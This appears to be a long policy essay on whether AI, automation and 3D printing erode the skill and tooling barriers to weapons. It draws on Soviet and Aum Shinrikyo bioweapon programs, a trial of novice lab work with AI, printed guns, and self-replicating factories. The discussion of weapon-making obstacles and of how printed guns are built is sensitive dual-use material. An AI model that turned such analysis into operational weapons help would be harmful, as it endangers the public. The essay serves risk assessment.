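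*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, gives an example of the difference between a document and a skill. A Soviet institute designed a biological weapon and sent a plant in Kazakhstan the full written protocols and samples, but the plant's staff couldn't reproduce the weapon. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the plant's equipment, staff and local conditions took another three years. The whole transfer took five years, and the final product differed from the original.

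Some tacit knowledge belongs to one person, who may not know they have it. Some is spread across a team, so no member has all of it, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds a third kind, which lies in an organisation's habits and management. Illegal programs are at a disadvantage because people who must keep secrets from each other can't easily learn from each other. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, found this effect in small programs as well as large ones.

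Her evidence comes from a few programs that used the methods of their time, and her witnesses were recalling events from decades earlier. But they were not simply defending the difficulty of their craft, since several first told her that a terrorist group could easily make a biological weapon. They changed their minds when she asked them to go through the process stage by stage and say who would do each part.

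In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) take the opposing view that AI safety assessments put too much faith in tacit knowledge as a barrier and so create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work and built a bomb. This is a good counterexample to the claim that written knowledge is never enough, but it is weaker evidence about biology, where the material is alive and varies with its surroundings.

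### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had more money and more scientific training than almost any other terrorist group, so its failures are useful evidence of what money and training can achieve. The best account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. It draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the sect. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* (Bleek) summarises its findings on biological weapons. By 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan and some two dozen properties. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological program had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and went on to doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

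Between 1990 and 1993 the sect produced hundreds of tons of material it believed was deadly and spread it around Tokyo from trucks and a rooftop. As far as anyone can tell, the material harmed no one. One member slipped into a production tank, nearly drowned and showed no sign of illness afterwards. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that the sect never had a dangerous organism, and that even if it had, it would probably have failed at a later stage.

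Some of this was due to a lack of skill. The head of the program had trained on viruses and had little practice handling the bacteria he was now trying to work with. His team could not keep its cultures uncontaminated or reliably tell what was in them. At the launch of the study, Danzig said that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). He thought chemistry was more forgiving, because a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

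Other failures had little to do with hands-on skill. The sect began mass production without evidence that its product worked, and it carried out an attack even after the material had no effect on laboratory mice. It avoided normal suppliers for fear of being traced. In 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the sect dismantled its weapons facilities because it expected a raid. Work resumed in 1992, mostly because the sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted it to. Only about a dozen people in his inner circle carried out the attacks, so few others could have told him what was going wrong.

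The chemical program did better but fell far short of its aims. The sect built a partly automated plant to produce nerve agent by the ton, but it never reached full production. Members made smaller amounts of sarin and killed people with it several times, most notoriously on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Even with automatic equipment, the sect still needed people who could design a chemical plant, get it running and find out why it leaked, and Iraq had the same trouble with the machines it bought.

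A good adviser, human or AI, could have caught several of these mistakes, but a leader who orders an attack after a failed test may not listen to an AI either. Bleek cautiously concludes that the sect's difficulties came partly from the weapons themselves and partly from its own bungling, and that another group might make fewer mistakes.

### Putting the skill into a procedure

Machines could replace a skilled person in several ways, and the oldest is to turn the skill into a procedure that a machine repeats. For the DNA-copying machine, for example, engineers found out which conditions skilled technicians had been getting right, then built equipment that controls those conditions every time. This requires measuring whatever affects the result, including things nobody has thought of as part of the procedure. It also requires many runs, because comparing one success with one failure rarely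 shows which of a dozen small differences was responsible.

The Soviet plant in Kazakhstan had written protocols that described what the designers did in their own building, but not how to adapt the process to different equipment and water. The designers may not have known which differences mattered. A fully instrumented laboratory would have recorded much more, but it might still have missed something its sensors did not measure.

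MacKenzie found similar limits in the American weapons factories of the 1980s. Computer-controlled machine tools had reduced the factories' dependence on skilled machinists but not ended it. For one inspection, engineers had tried several instruments and found none as good as a trained worker's eye. Modern computer vision would have a better chance of learning to do this inspection if someone recorded enough examples.

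A cloud laboratory is a building full of automated instruments that customers operate over the internet. Customers write their experiments as computer instructions, and the machines carry them out with help from a small staff. Every customer's work runs on the same equipment, so nobody has to transfer the skill or adapt the procedure to a new building. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment based on the results of the last one.

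These laboratories are good at work made up of standard steps, such as measuring out liquids, mixing them, heating them and analysing the result. They can run many small samples at once and record exactly what they did to each. They are much less useful for jobs that need unusual instruments or large quantities, or that involve building an object. People still deliver supplies, load samples and deal with breakdowns, and general-purpose robots are not yet dexterous enough to take over all of that.

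The number of cloud laboratories is uncertain. RAND, an American research organisation, counted 15 organisations with one in 2025, while a 2026 estimate was that only a handful sell open access. Both can be right, because a company can run a laboratory remotely but reserve it for its own scientists and partners. The smaller number matters for an outsider who hopes to rent skill, and those few providers can screen their customers.

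### Coaching a beginner

AI could also coach an untrained person through the work. The AI needs correct knowledge of the job, and the person has to describe problems accurately, or photograph them, and then carry out the advice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that beginners can do their part. AI instructions can contain serious errors, and a beginner who doesn't know what a normal result looks like can't spot them.

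AI seems to be an excellent coach when judged by written tests. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology problems that people solve on a screen.

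Real laboratory work has gone differently so far. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial, run from June to August 2025, with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and a description of the goals of five tasks, which together modelled a difficult procedure in virology. Nobody got instructions or help from a human. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The assessors did not know who was in which group. Each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or about four weeks of full-time work.

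The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks. The researchers had estimated this themselves when they planned the trial, and had also asked subject experts and highly accurate forecasters.

| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning estimate | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
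| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The AI made no visible difference to the main result, and everyone had underestimated how hard the work was. But only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

The more detailed results favour the AI group a little. It did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group had reached the step. Combining all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, far less than the fourfold gain on a screen. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced success, to 2.62.

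The detailed results don't clearly show that tacit knowledge was what the novices lacked. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult, because it depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, and people usually learn it from a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices managed it without AI, and 69 percent managed it with AI. The AI helped least with a task that depended on precise technical choices, where the models often gave wrong answers. Those were errors in explicit knowledge, the kind that better models tend not to make.

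Some results also suggested that text is a poor way to teach handiwork. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the AI was helping them, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the model. Those who used the AI more were not noticeably more successful at growing cells, so more access alone would probably not have changed much.

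Models have improved much since August 2025, and people have become more used to working with them. An assistant that watches through a camera and demonstrates each movement would also be a different kind of coach from the ones in this trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. But the trial was also easier than a real project, because the laboratory was already built and stocked, the researchers had simplified some tasks, and nobody had to join the separate tasks into one continuous process. Still, nine people with almost no experience finished the core tasks after about a month's work without a teacher, which suggests that these tasks did not need much of the tacit knowledge that may take years beside a master to acquire.

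### Learning by trial

The last option is for the machine to learn the skill itself by trying something, measuring the result and adjusting. This doesn't require an expert to copy, but the machine must be able to measure each result quickly and cheaply, and to survive its failures.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with an automated laboratory, published a large-scale example. GPT-5 proposed recipes for producing a protein, Ginkgo's machines tried them and measured how much protein came out, and the model used the results to choose the next batch. After about 36,000 experiments, which would have taken a technician doing ten a day almost ten years, the model had cut the cost of producing the protein by about 40 percent.

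People still chose the goal, built the laboratory, prepared and handled the ingredients, and improved the protocol. The AI mainly replaced the experienced scientist's sense of what to try next, a part of skill that experts often find hard to explain. The machines replaced the technician's manual skill, but only for movements that engineers had already automated.

For another laboratory project, OpenAI picked an unusually suitable problem. It says it chose a common reaction partly because the components are well controlled, unlike those in living cells, and because there is one clear quantity to improve. Many skills have no single measure like this. The number of possible trials can also be large. A process with ten settings and three options for each has 59,049 combinations. Software can skip most of them by learning from early results, but it needs those results first. A laboratory that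 runs hundreds of tiny samples at once can supply them in days, while a maker who runs one trial at a time and waits a month for each result gets only twelve a year.

Weapons tests are especially hard to learn from. The American nuclear laboratories adjusted their simulation programs to match explosive tests, which were expensive and limited in number. Each test destroyed the instruments nearest the explosion and yielded mostly a few overall figures. Designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured power came within 25 percent of it. An AI designer would start with the same thin data. For an illegal group, the tests would also be the part of the project that outsiders were most likely to notice.

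A machine can still learn the ordinary skills that go into a weapon by trial and error, since most of them have harmless uses. A robot can practise machining metal or handling liquids thousands of times in a legitimate workshop without anyone mentioning a weapon. Skills specific to the weapon are harder to learn this way, and so is combining the stages into something that works.

### A permanent barrier, or missing data?

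MacKenzie and Spinardi defined tacit knowledge as knowledge that people have not made fully explicit, and perhaps cannot. The dispute about AI depends on whether they can. If people have simply never recorded enough of what they do, then cameras, sensors and robots that can repeat a task many times can supply the missing knowledge, but if some skills can pass only from person to person, machines will always need people who have them.

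The evidence favours the second view for most skills. Helix 2.5 improved at folding towels by training on recordings of people who could not have written down everything their fingers were doing. Nobody can read the rules for folding a towel out of the network's millions of numbers either. In that sense its knowledge is still tacit, but anyone with the file can copy it to another robot in minutes.

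MacKenzie and Spinardi could reasonably assume in 1995 that knowledge nobody could write down could not be copied. A neural network can hold such knowledge and still be copied. Neural networks could also preserve a team's shared knowledge, which is lost when human specialists part. A company can save a group of AI systems with the full record of their work and restart them later.

The missing data is still hard to get. The people with skills specific to biological weapons worked in programs that mostly ended decades ago, and they left no video. Nuclear designers are still working, but they are few and work in secret. A state with an existing program has the best chance of replacing its experts, because it could record them and train a system on their work. A terrorist group has no such experts, so it would have to rely on skills that AI learned from ordinary industry and science, then work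 out the rest by trial and error, with little feedback and while trying to avoid notice.

So the skill barrier will probably fall first where a weapon needs little beyond ordinary industrial or laboratory skills and the maker can easily check each step, and last longest where the only real test is the finished weapon. The 2025 trial doesn't show how fast this will happen, because it tested language models as advisers to beginners and didn't include robots or self-driving laboratories.

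Automation also makes it harder to uninvent a technology by letting the skills behind it die out. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that a gap of two generations might be enough for nuclear weapons skills to disappear. If a laboratory has trained a machine to do the work before that happens, the skills will last as long as somebody keeps the machine's software and a computer that can run it.

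## Tooling: 3D printers and other machines that make many kinds of parts

A robot with all of a machinist's knowledge still needs a lathe. 3D printing is the best test so far of whether a general-purpose machine can lower this tooling barrier. Inventors patented the first printers in the 1980s. In 2015, analysts made fairly specific forecasts of what printers would do for weapons makers, and enough time has now passed to check them.

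### From file to object

3D printing, or additive manufacturing, takes four steps, as Grand-Clément and Reinertsen explain in *Additive Manufacturing of Conventional Military Equipment* (2026), a primer for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Suppose the knob on an old cooker has broken and the manufacturer no longer sells replacements.

1. Someone makes a three-dimensional model of the knob in design software, from measurements or by scanning the broken one.
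2. Slicing software divides the model into thin layers and writes the printer's instructions, which cover where to put material, how hot and fast to run, and where to build temporary supports under parts that would otherwise sag.
3. The printer makes the knob one layer at a time. A desktop printer usually melts a plastic filament and draws each layer with a nozzle. Many metal printers spread a thin bed of powder, melt the shape of the layer with a laser, and then spread more powder on top.
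4. Someone finishes the knob by snapping off the supports and sanding it. A metal part may also need heat treatment, machining, polishing or coating, and then an inspection.

Computer-controlled cutting also starts from a digital file, but the machine removes material from a solid block. Kelley (2017), in *Is Three-Dimensional (3D) Printing a Nuclear Proliferation Tool?*, compares cutting to carving marble, and printing to building up a figure in clay. A cutting tool has to reach every surface it shapes, so it can't hollow out a winding channel inside a part. Printers can make such channels, which sometimes lets engineers replace an assembly with a single piece. Suckau (2025), in *Additive Manufacturing in the Military Technology Sector*, a study for the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, describes a jet-engine fuel nozzle that used to consist of 18 cast parts and is now printed as one.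 But the block used for cutting has often been rolled or forged, so engineers know how strong it is, and cutting usually leaves a smoother and more accurate surface. Some machines do both, printing a rough shape and then cutting it to size.

Printing also makes moulds unnecessary. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mould for a bottle cap costs $20,000 and each moulded cap costs 10 cents, while a printed cap costs $5 and needs no mould. Printing is cheaper for anyone who wants fewer than about 4,000 caps. For a million caps, moulding costs $120,000 and printing costs $5 million. Large runs are also slow to print, because the thousandth cap takes about as long as the first, and halving the layer thickness to get a finer surface roughly doubles the time. So a printer is most useful to someone who wants small numbers of many different things, which describes a small group better than an army.

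### After the printer stops

The printing step has become easy for plastic parts. Desktop printers start at about €200, and a beginner can often print a cooker knob from someone else's file on the day the machine arrives. Printing in metal is harder. According to Suckau, most professional printers cost between €20,000 and €100,000, and industrial ones can cost more.

A metal printer also needs other machines around it, so buying one may not remove the need for a workshop. Each new layer shrinks as it cools, while the metal below has already set, and this leaves stresses that can warp or crack the part. A furnace can relieve the stresses, but heating may change the part's dimensions. The part's rough surface also makes it more likely to fail after repeated use, so a machinist often has to cut and polish it.

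Skill is needed before and after printing. A designer has to know which shapes will print well and how to adjust the instructions when they don't. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen report that a shortage of such people holds back the more advanced kinds of printing. Inspection is also difficult, because two parts printed from the same file can differ in strength if the machine, powder or settings differ, and the flaws may be deep inside. People also have much less experience with printed metal than with cast metal, which they have made for thousands of years.

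Often the only thorough way to test a part's strength is to break it. A maker who has no other evidence and wants to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one part in 100 is defective has to destroy 299 parts, even if every one passes. A large manufacturer can spread that cost over years of production and use the results to set up sensors that reduce the need for later tests, but someone who wants ten parts can't. Suckau reports that testing and approval currently take about five years for critical aerospace parts.

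The Royal Netherlands Navy has got round some of these problems for simple parts. It appears to be the only navy with a printer on every ship, and its crews print from a shared library of files. For instance, engineers designed and tested an antenna bracket on land, then added it to the library. The file contains their design work, so a sailor who could not have designed the bracket can now make one at sea. This works because the bracket is small, the material is plastic or a plastic composite, and the ships all use the same make of printer.

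### A toaster from the ground up

The printer's own motors, electronics and heated nozzle come from factories full of machines that were made in other factories.

Thomas Thwaites, a design student in London, showed how long such a chain can be. In 2008 he bought a toaster for £3.94, took it apart and set out to make his own from raw materials he gathered around Britain. The toaster he bought had 404 parts, according to The Marginalian (2011). The V&A's *The Toaster Project* describes how Thwaites collected iron ore from the Forest of Dean, mica from the Scottish mountains, and acidic water containing dissolved copper from Anglesey. He carved a mould for the plastic case out of a block of wood. The Victoria and Albert Museum now owns the toaster he made.

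Iron gave him trouble. In an interview for Machine Design's *A toast to reverse engineering*, he admitted he had expected smelting to be easy because people had been doing it for thousands of years. His improvised furnace failed, and he broke his own rules by smelting the ore in a microwave oven. He went through three ovens and consulted a professor of mineral processing before he had enough iron, according to Metropolis' *The Cost of Convenience*. A microwave oven is more complicated than a toaster, so his shortcut depended on more industry than a toaster does.

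Thomas Thwaites's handmade toaster took nine months and cost £1,187.54, about 300 times the price of the shop-bought toaster he was copying. In Dezeen's *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites*, he called his version a "half-baked, handmade pastiche" of the original.

A factory stamps a steel toaster part in a press, between hardened steel shapes called dies. Toolmakers cut the dies on machine tools, whose screws and bearings were made on other machine tools. Errors can pass along this chain. A traditional lathe cuts a screw thread by following its own main screw, so a fault in that screw reappears in every thread the lathe cuts. Toolmakers had to measure and correct for such faults to make a better screw than the one they started with, and reaching modern accuracy took generations.

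Hobbyists don't have to repeat any of this, because they can buy a machine that already incorporates it for €200. For a small maker, the tooling barrier therefore depends mostly on what is for sale and to whom. A country under sanctions is closer to Thwaites's position. If nobody will sell it a machine, it has to make one, along with any tools it lacks for the job. That is why people who study nuclear weapons worried about a machine that could make many of the parts on a sanctions list.

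### The argument over printing the bomb

In *3-D Printing the Bomb?*, the political scientists Volpe and Kroenig (2015) compared building a nuclear weapon to a jigsaw puzzle in which one of the hardest parts is getting the pieces. A country that tries to buy or build specialised parts usually alerts other governments to what it is doing. They argued that a country with a printer and the right files could make many of those parts itself, quickly and cheaply, in a workshop that would be easier to hide. It would need little technical skill, because digital files take "most of the skill out of fabrication". They didn't claim this had happened yet, but they wanted governments to act before it led to a cascade of new nuclear states. PNNL (2016), an abstract published that January by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, also described the concerns as "worthy of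 serious consideration".

Amy Nelson, a former analyst at the US State Department, replied within six weeks in *The Truth About 3-D Printing and Nuclear Proliferation* (Nelson, 2015). She agreed that printing was changing the spread of weapons but thought that conventional arms were the more immediate danger. Enthusiasts were already printing working guns at home. By the time the US government had one group's gun files taken off the internet in 2013, people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times. She argued that nuclear parts were a less immediate danger because they would still need a great deal of expert finishing, and because governments already restricted exports of the key materials, including in powdered form. Her broader concern was that export controls were developed for objects that cross borders, while anyone can put a file on the internet.

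Kelley, who had managed plutonium research at Livermore and later led inspection work for the International Atomic Energy Agency in countries such as Iraq and Libya, examined the question in more technical detail. He concluded that printing a complete nuclear weapon is not credible, and that printing usually gives no advantage to a group, or even a state, trying to build one in secret.

Kelley's main reason is that a copy can have the right shape but the wrong properties. In the 1990s Los Alamos printed a full model of a warhead in coloured plastic, which helped to show officials what it would look like and to train workers to assemble it, but was not a step towards printing a real one. He also gives the example of a samurai sword, whose strength comes from repeated forging. Printing a steel copy would save no work, because a smith would still have to forge it just as many times.

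He adds that the powders would be as hard to obtain as the solid materials, and that developing a new process makes little sense for someone who wants only one weapon. A state might want thousands of identical parts for its factories, but it usually has other ways to make them.

Kelley was partly answering the claim that a printer could make a complete weapon. Volpe and Kroenig had written only about printing pieces of a nuclear program, and a 2017 post on the PRIF Blog, from the same Frankfurt institute, points out that no one was making that claim. Kelley accepted that printing could help a state make some supporting parts for its plants, and that export authorities should watch for this. The two sides disagreed mainly over whether a printer could make the parts that are hardest to get. Kelley thought these parts were hard to get largely because they need exceptional materials or strength,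 so printing would help with them least.

### What militaries print now

According to Suckau, none of the worst-case scenarios for 3D printing, including printed weapons of mass destruction, had come true by October 2025. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen, who interviewed 13 experts between November 2025 and February 2026, found that armed forces use printing mainly to make parts, not yet entire weapon systems. Drones are a partial exception because makers can print whole airframes, though the motors and electronics usually come from elsewhere.

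A secret nuclear program would not publicize its use of printers, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that no country has printed a useful part. It is stronger evidence that the cascade Volpe and Kroenig feared has not happened, because several new nuclear states would be hard to miss.

Conventional arms makers are also secretive. Many advertise their printing capability but rarely name the parts they print, and Suckau suspects that this hides slow progress. Several well-known demonstrations seem not to have led to regular production. The Dutch company Damen Shipyards printed a ship's propeller in the late 2010s but never put it into regular production because of cost and regulation. In 2017 the US Navy and Oak Ridge National Laboratory unveiled a printed submarine hull, and there has been no public word of further prototypes or tests. A more recent project printed a submarine tail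 section in under five weeks, compared with the usual 17 months, but the part then had to wait for safety testing.

Grand-Clément and Reinertsen give four reasons for the slow progress: intellectual property, the difficulty of certifying parts that vary in quality, the shortage of skilled people, and poor suitability for mass production. An illegal weapons maker can ignore patents and certificates, but it still has to deal with the flaws that certification is meant to find, and it probably has more trouble than a defence company hiring people who could find them.

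Printing has helped armies most with repairs. During the US invasion of Iraq, replacement parts took an average of 40 days to arrive. A printer near the front can make a simple part in days or less, including parts for old vehicles whose manufacturer has stopped making spares. Some companies now sell small factories in shipping containers, each with a printer and the machines to finish the parts it makes.

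### Ukraine and Myanmar

Ukraine has tested printing on a much larger scale. One volunteer network, Druk Army, reportedly delivered 11 million printed items to the front in 2024, weighing about 277 tons in total. That averages about 25 grams each, so most must have been very small. Suckau describes volunteers and companies supplying plastic drone parts, casings and accessories. Ukrainian forces have also used printers from the United States and Australia to make metal spares, such as hinges for old armoured personnel carriers.

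The volunteers made eleven million items in a year by running many slow machines at once, even though printing is supposed to be bad at mass production. If a desktop printer uses half a kilogram of plastic a day (an assumed figure), about 1,500 printers could have made all of them in that time, and at entry-level prices those printers would have cost roughly €300,000. Removing, cleaning and packing the parts would be expensive for a company, but the volunteers did it unpaid. The network could also spread over thousands of homes, so no single strike could stop it.

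The war also made people willing to accept parts that a peacetime army would reject. If a plastic bracket on a cheap drone breaks, the army loses a drone that it might well have lost anyway. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen note that the US Department of Defense has recently relaxed its requirements for printed drone components, while armed forces are more cautious about critical parts in vehicles that carry people. In Ukraine, printed parts supplement conventional supply but don't replace it. Industry still makes the artillery and armoured vehicles, and the explosives in improvised munitions presumably come from conventional weapons. Outsiders don't have enough data to say how effective the printed items are.

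Printing was most valuable to the rebels fighting Myanmar's military government when they could not get enough conventional guns, so they printed their own with online help from supporters abroad. According to one account that Suckau cites, they relied on printed guns mainly until they found ways to obtain conventional ones. A 2026 report from the UN institute, quoted by Grand-Clément and Reinertsen, gives printing a more lasting role, calling it "a key enabler" for making small arms and munitions, as well as some structural drone parts. Both may be right if the rebels stopped relying on printed guns but kept using printers for other things.

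### Home-made guns in police records

Nelson's forecast about private gun makers has held up well. Printed gun designs have improved steadily since 2013, when the files for the first working one appeared online and many people dismissed it as crude. People have used printed guns in crimes and terrorist attacks. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen still judge them generally less durable and more prone to defects than factory-made guns.

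The name "printed gun" is a little misleading, because Suckau knows of no working firearm that came entirely from a printer. The most reliable designs combine printed and metal parts, and the largest category is guns that people build from conventional parts and a few printed ones. Making a printed gun still takes a fair amount of skill, time and experiment. Printing has reduced the number of controlled parts that a gun maker needs, but it hasn't made the whole process automatic.

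Official figures usually count all home-made guns together, including those assembled from kits without a printer. The *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment* by ATF, the US firearms regulator, reports that the number recovered in crimes rose by almost 1,600 percent between 2017 and 2023. The 2023 total was the highest on record, according to The Trace (2025), and Urban Milwaukee publishes the Justice Department's yearly totals. For printed guns alone, the campaign group Everytown found 20 cities with five years of data, according to WBHM's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes*. *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (Kriegstein, 2026) reports figures from New York City's police.

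| Guns that police recovered | Earlier year | Later year | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| All home-made guns, United States | 1,629 (2017) | 27,490 (2023) | 17 |
| Printed guns only, 20 US cities | 32 (2020) | 325 (2024) | 10 |
| All home-made guns, New York City | 10 (2020) | 293 (2025) | 29 |

These figures count guns that police found and reported, so some of the increase may come from officers looking harder or recognising more of them. But the national figures for 2017 to 2023 include nearly 1,700 guns linked to homicides.

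More recent figures from New York suggest that the law curbs gun kits more than printed guns. Police there had seized 199 home-made guns by August 10, 2026, up from 168 over the same period in 2025 but well below the 304 of 2024. A police spokesperson attributed the decline since 2024 to enforcement, lawsuits against sellers, and laws restricting shipments into the city, but said that printed guns were still increasing. This makes sense because kits have to be shipped, whereas the design files for printed guns can be downloaded. Even so, home-made guns of all kinds were only about 6 percent of the guns that New York police seized in 2026. Most American criminals can get a factory-made gun more easily, and in the European Union the most common illicitly manufactured guns are conversions of existing ones.

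Printers offer more of an advantage in countries with stricter gun laws. New Zealand police seized 67 illegal firearms and 1,489 printed parts in a single week in October 2026, according to News Wire's *39 arrested, 67 guns seized in NZ trans-Tasman firearms crackdown* (2026). That week, officers searching one address in Canterbury found five printers, one of them running, and more than 300 firearms, parts and rounds of ammunition, according to a police statement in LiveNews.co.nz's *One before the courts after hundreds of illegal 3D printed firearms, parts* (2026). Only five of the printed guns were fully operational. The others might have worked later, as the police warned, but finding so few working guns among so many items suggests that printing the parts was easier than turning them into working guns.

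### Would better machines follow the same pattern?

So far, printing has lowered the tooling barrier most for small, simple objects made of materials that tolerate small errors. A plastic drone part can be slightly the wrong shape, costs very little and can be tested quickly. Printing has helped least with metal parts that have to survive great stress, where a hidden flaw matters and may not be found until the part fails. Volpe and Kroenig described printing as quick, cheap and nearly free of skill, which was about right for simple plastic parts but wrong for highly stressed metal ones. People who dismissed the first printed guns made the opposite mistake and underestimated the technology, because they judged it by an early example.

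Some of the obstacles are faults in current machines that engineers are working to fix. Aircraft makers already have certification for a load-bearing printed metal part, and space companies have built and tested printed rocket engines. Researchers are fitting printers with sensors and using machine learning to spot defects as they form. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen expect AI to help at every stage, from proposing shapes and simulating their performance to monitoring the printer and certifying the result.

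Better monitoring would probably matter more than faster printing. If a printer could measure each layer, correct its own errors and produce reliable evidence that the finished part was sound, makers would not have to destroy hundreds of samples in testing. The same file would give nearly the same part on any such machine. A file would then convey an expert's skill in making metal parts as well as it does for a plastic bracket on a Dutch ship. Robots could take over the finishing by moving parts between a printer, a furnace, a cutting machine and a measuring machine. Together, these machines would be much closer to universal fabrication than any printer alone. They would be expensive at first, so states and large companies would benefit long before individuals did.

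Other obstacles come from the requirements of the object, whichever machine makes it. If a part has to be as strong as forged steel, a better printer helps only if it can reach that strength without forging. Kelley expected some of these limits to last for decades. His estimate depends on the pace of materials research, which AI may speed up, so it deserves less confidence now than in 2017. A printer also can't supply its own feedstock, and for a nuclear weapon the fissile material would remain scarce even if every other part were easy to print.

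Designers can sometimes change the object to suit the machine. A worldwide community of hobbyists improved printed guns this way, altering the designs so that cheap plastic printers could make more of each gun and fewer of the remaining parts were legally controlled. The printers got better too, but redesign accounted for much of the improvement, and later users got the new designs for free. AI that is good at engineering could do the same for other products, and much faster. Redesign works best when the maker can accept a cruder product, as a rebel army can and an air force usually can't. It doesn't help when the physics of a weapon requires a particular material or an exact shape.

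Simple parts will probably still become easy to make before difficult ones, because a machine that can make a difficult part can make a simple one more easily. More parts will become easy to make, but the history of desktop printers is a poor guide to how fast. The first printed gun came about thirty years after the first patents, partly because some printers could not come into wide commercial use until early patents expired. The time needed to qualify a critical aerospace part, now five years, is a useful measure of progress. If it fell to a few weeks, and operators with little training could get the same results, machines would have taken over much of the skilled work that metal printing now requires.

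## Factories that build more factories

An AI-run workshop with robots and printers could replace its human workers, but someone still has to make the robots and printers. As long as people make them, the supply depends on the number of workers. A workforce that can build 1,000 robots a year will have built 10,000 after ten years. If robots can build robots, and each makes one more every year, a first batch of 1,000 becomes 2,000 after one year, 4,000 after two and about a million after ten. Forethought calls rapid growth of this kind an industrial explosion.

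According to *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026), this growth sustains itself only if each robot does enough work over its lifetime to produce more than one new robot. If a robot lasts five years and does a quarter of the work needed to build a new one each year, it produces 1.25 robots and the population grows. If it does only 0.15 of that work each year, it produces 0.75, and the population shrinks unless people build the rest.

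Machines can multiply quickly without copying themselves. In the main scenario of Zaccone and colleagues, ordinary human-run industry raises the number of humanoids from about 10,000 in 2025 to a billion in 2050, doubling it every 18 months. Output of a new product can grow that quickly because it starts by using a tiny share of the world's steel, factories and workers. Doubling all of industry is much harder, because there is no larger economy outside it to draw on. Robots match people in number by 2050 only in a deliberately extreme test in which they start making each other early.

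### Von Neumann's machine and the factory on the Moon

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to seriously study whether a machine could copy itself. Some people thought this was logically impossible because the machine would need to contain a full description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

Von Neumann solved this by using the description twice. He imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts, with a tape of instructions. The machine follows the instructions to build a second body from the parts. Then it copies the tape into the new body, without interpreting it, and switches the new machine on. Because the tape is simply copied, it only has to describe the body and not itself, which avoids an endless chain of descriptions. He later proved that self-copying is possible in a mathematical version of the problem, a grid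 of cells that can each be in one of 29 states.

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the record of a 1980 summer study, points out that a machine can copy itself more easily if it is supplied with ready-made parts. If the parts are complex enough, copying becomes trivial. A robot that only had to put a fuse into an otherwise finished robot could "reproduce" in seconds. The study examined whether a factory could copy itself starting from soil.

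Its design was a 100-ton "seed" that would land on the Moon. Robots would melt the lunar soil into paving slabs, set up the factory on top and roof it with solar cells. Other robots would dig up more soil, and the factory would extract the elements it needed, make parts and assemble them. After a year of unpacking, the factory would produce 100 tons of its own components every working year.

If each factory built its copies alone, there would be 512 factories after ten working years. If they all worked together, growth would be faster because each finished piece could start helping sooner. In the best case, adding the tenth factory would take a tenth of a year and adding the hundredth would take a hundredth, giving 12,367 factories after ten working years. NASA's figure of roughly four billion tons of output a year after 18 years depends on this perfect cooperation. With simple doubling,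 output after 18 years would be about 13 million tons a year, nearly 300 times less. The study allowed two calendar years for every working year, presumably because a solar factory would stop during the long lunar night. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who reported on the same work, called the numbers crude estimates meant as a proof of principle.

### Closure, and the parts a factory can't make

Closure is the share of a production system's parts and inputs that the system can make for itself. Designers can check it by listing every part in the factory and asking whether the factory could make each one. If it can't make a certain bearing, they can add a machine that does, but that machine may add new parts to the list.

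According to Freitas and Zachary, the list of parts a factory needs to copy itself ends only if making each part requires, on average, less than one new part. If a factory starts with 1,000 parts and each requires an average of half a new part, the list grows to 1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on, or 2,000 in all. At an average of 0.9, it grows to 10,000. The factory also has to make enough of each part, fast enough. The world economy already makes all its own machines, so a closed set of machines must exist, but nobody in the 1980 study knew how small one could be.

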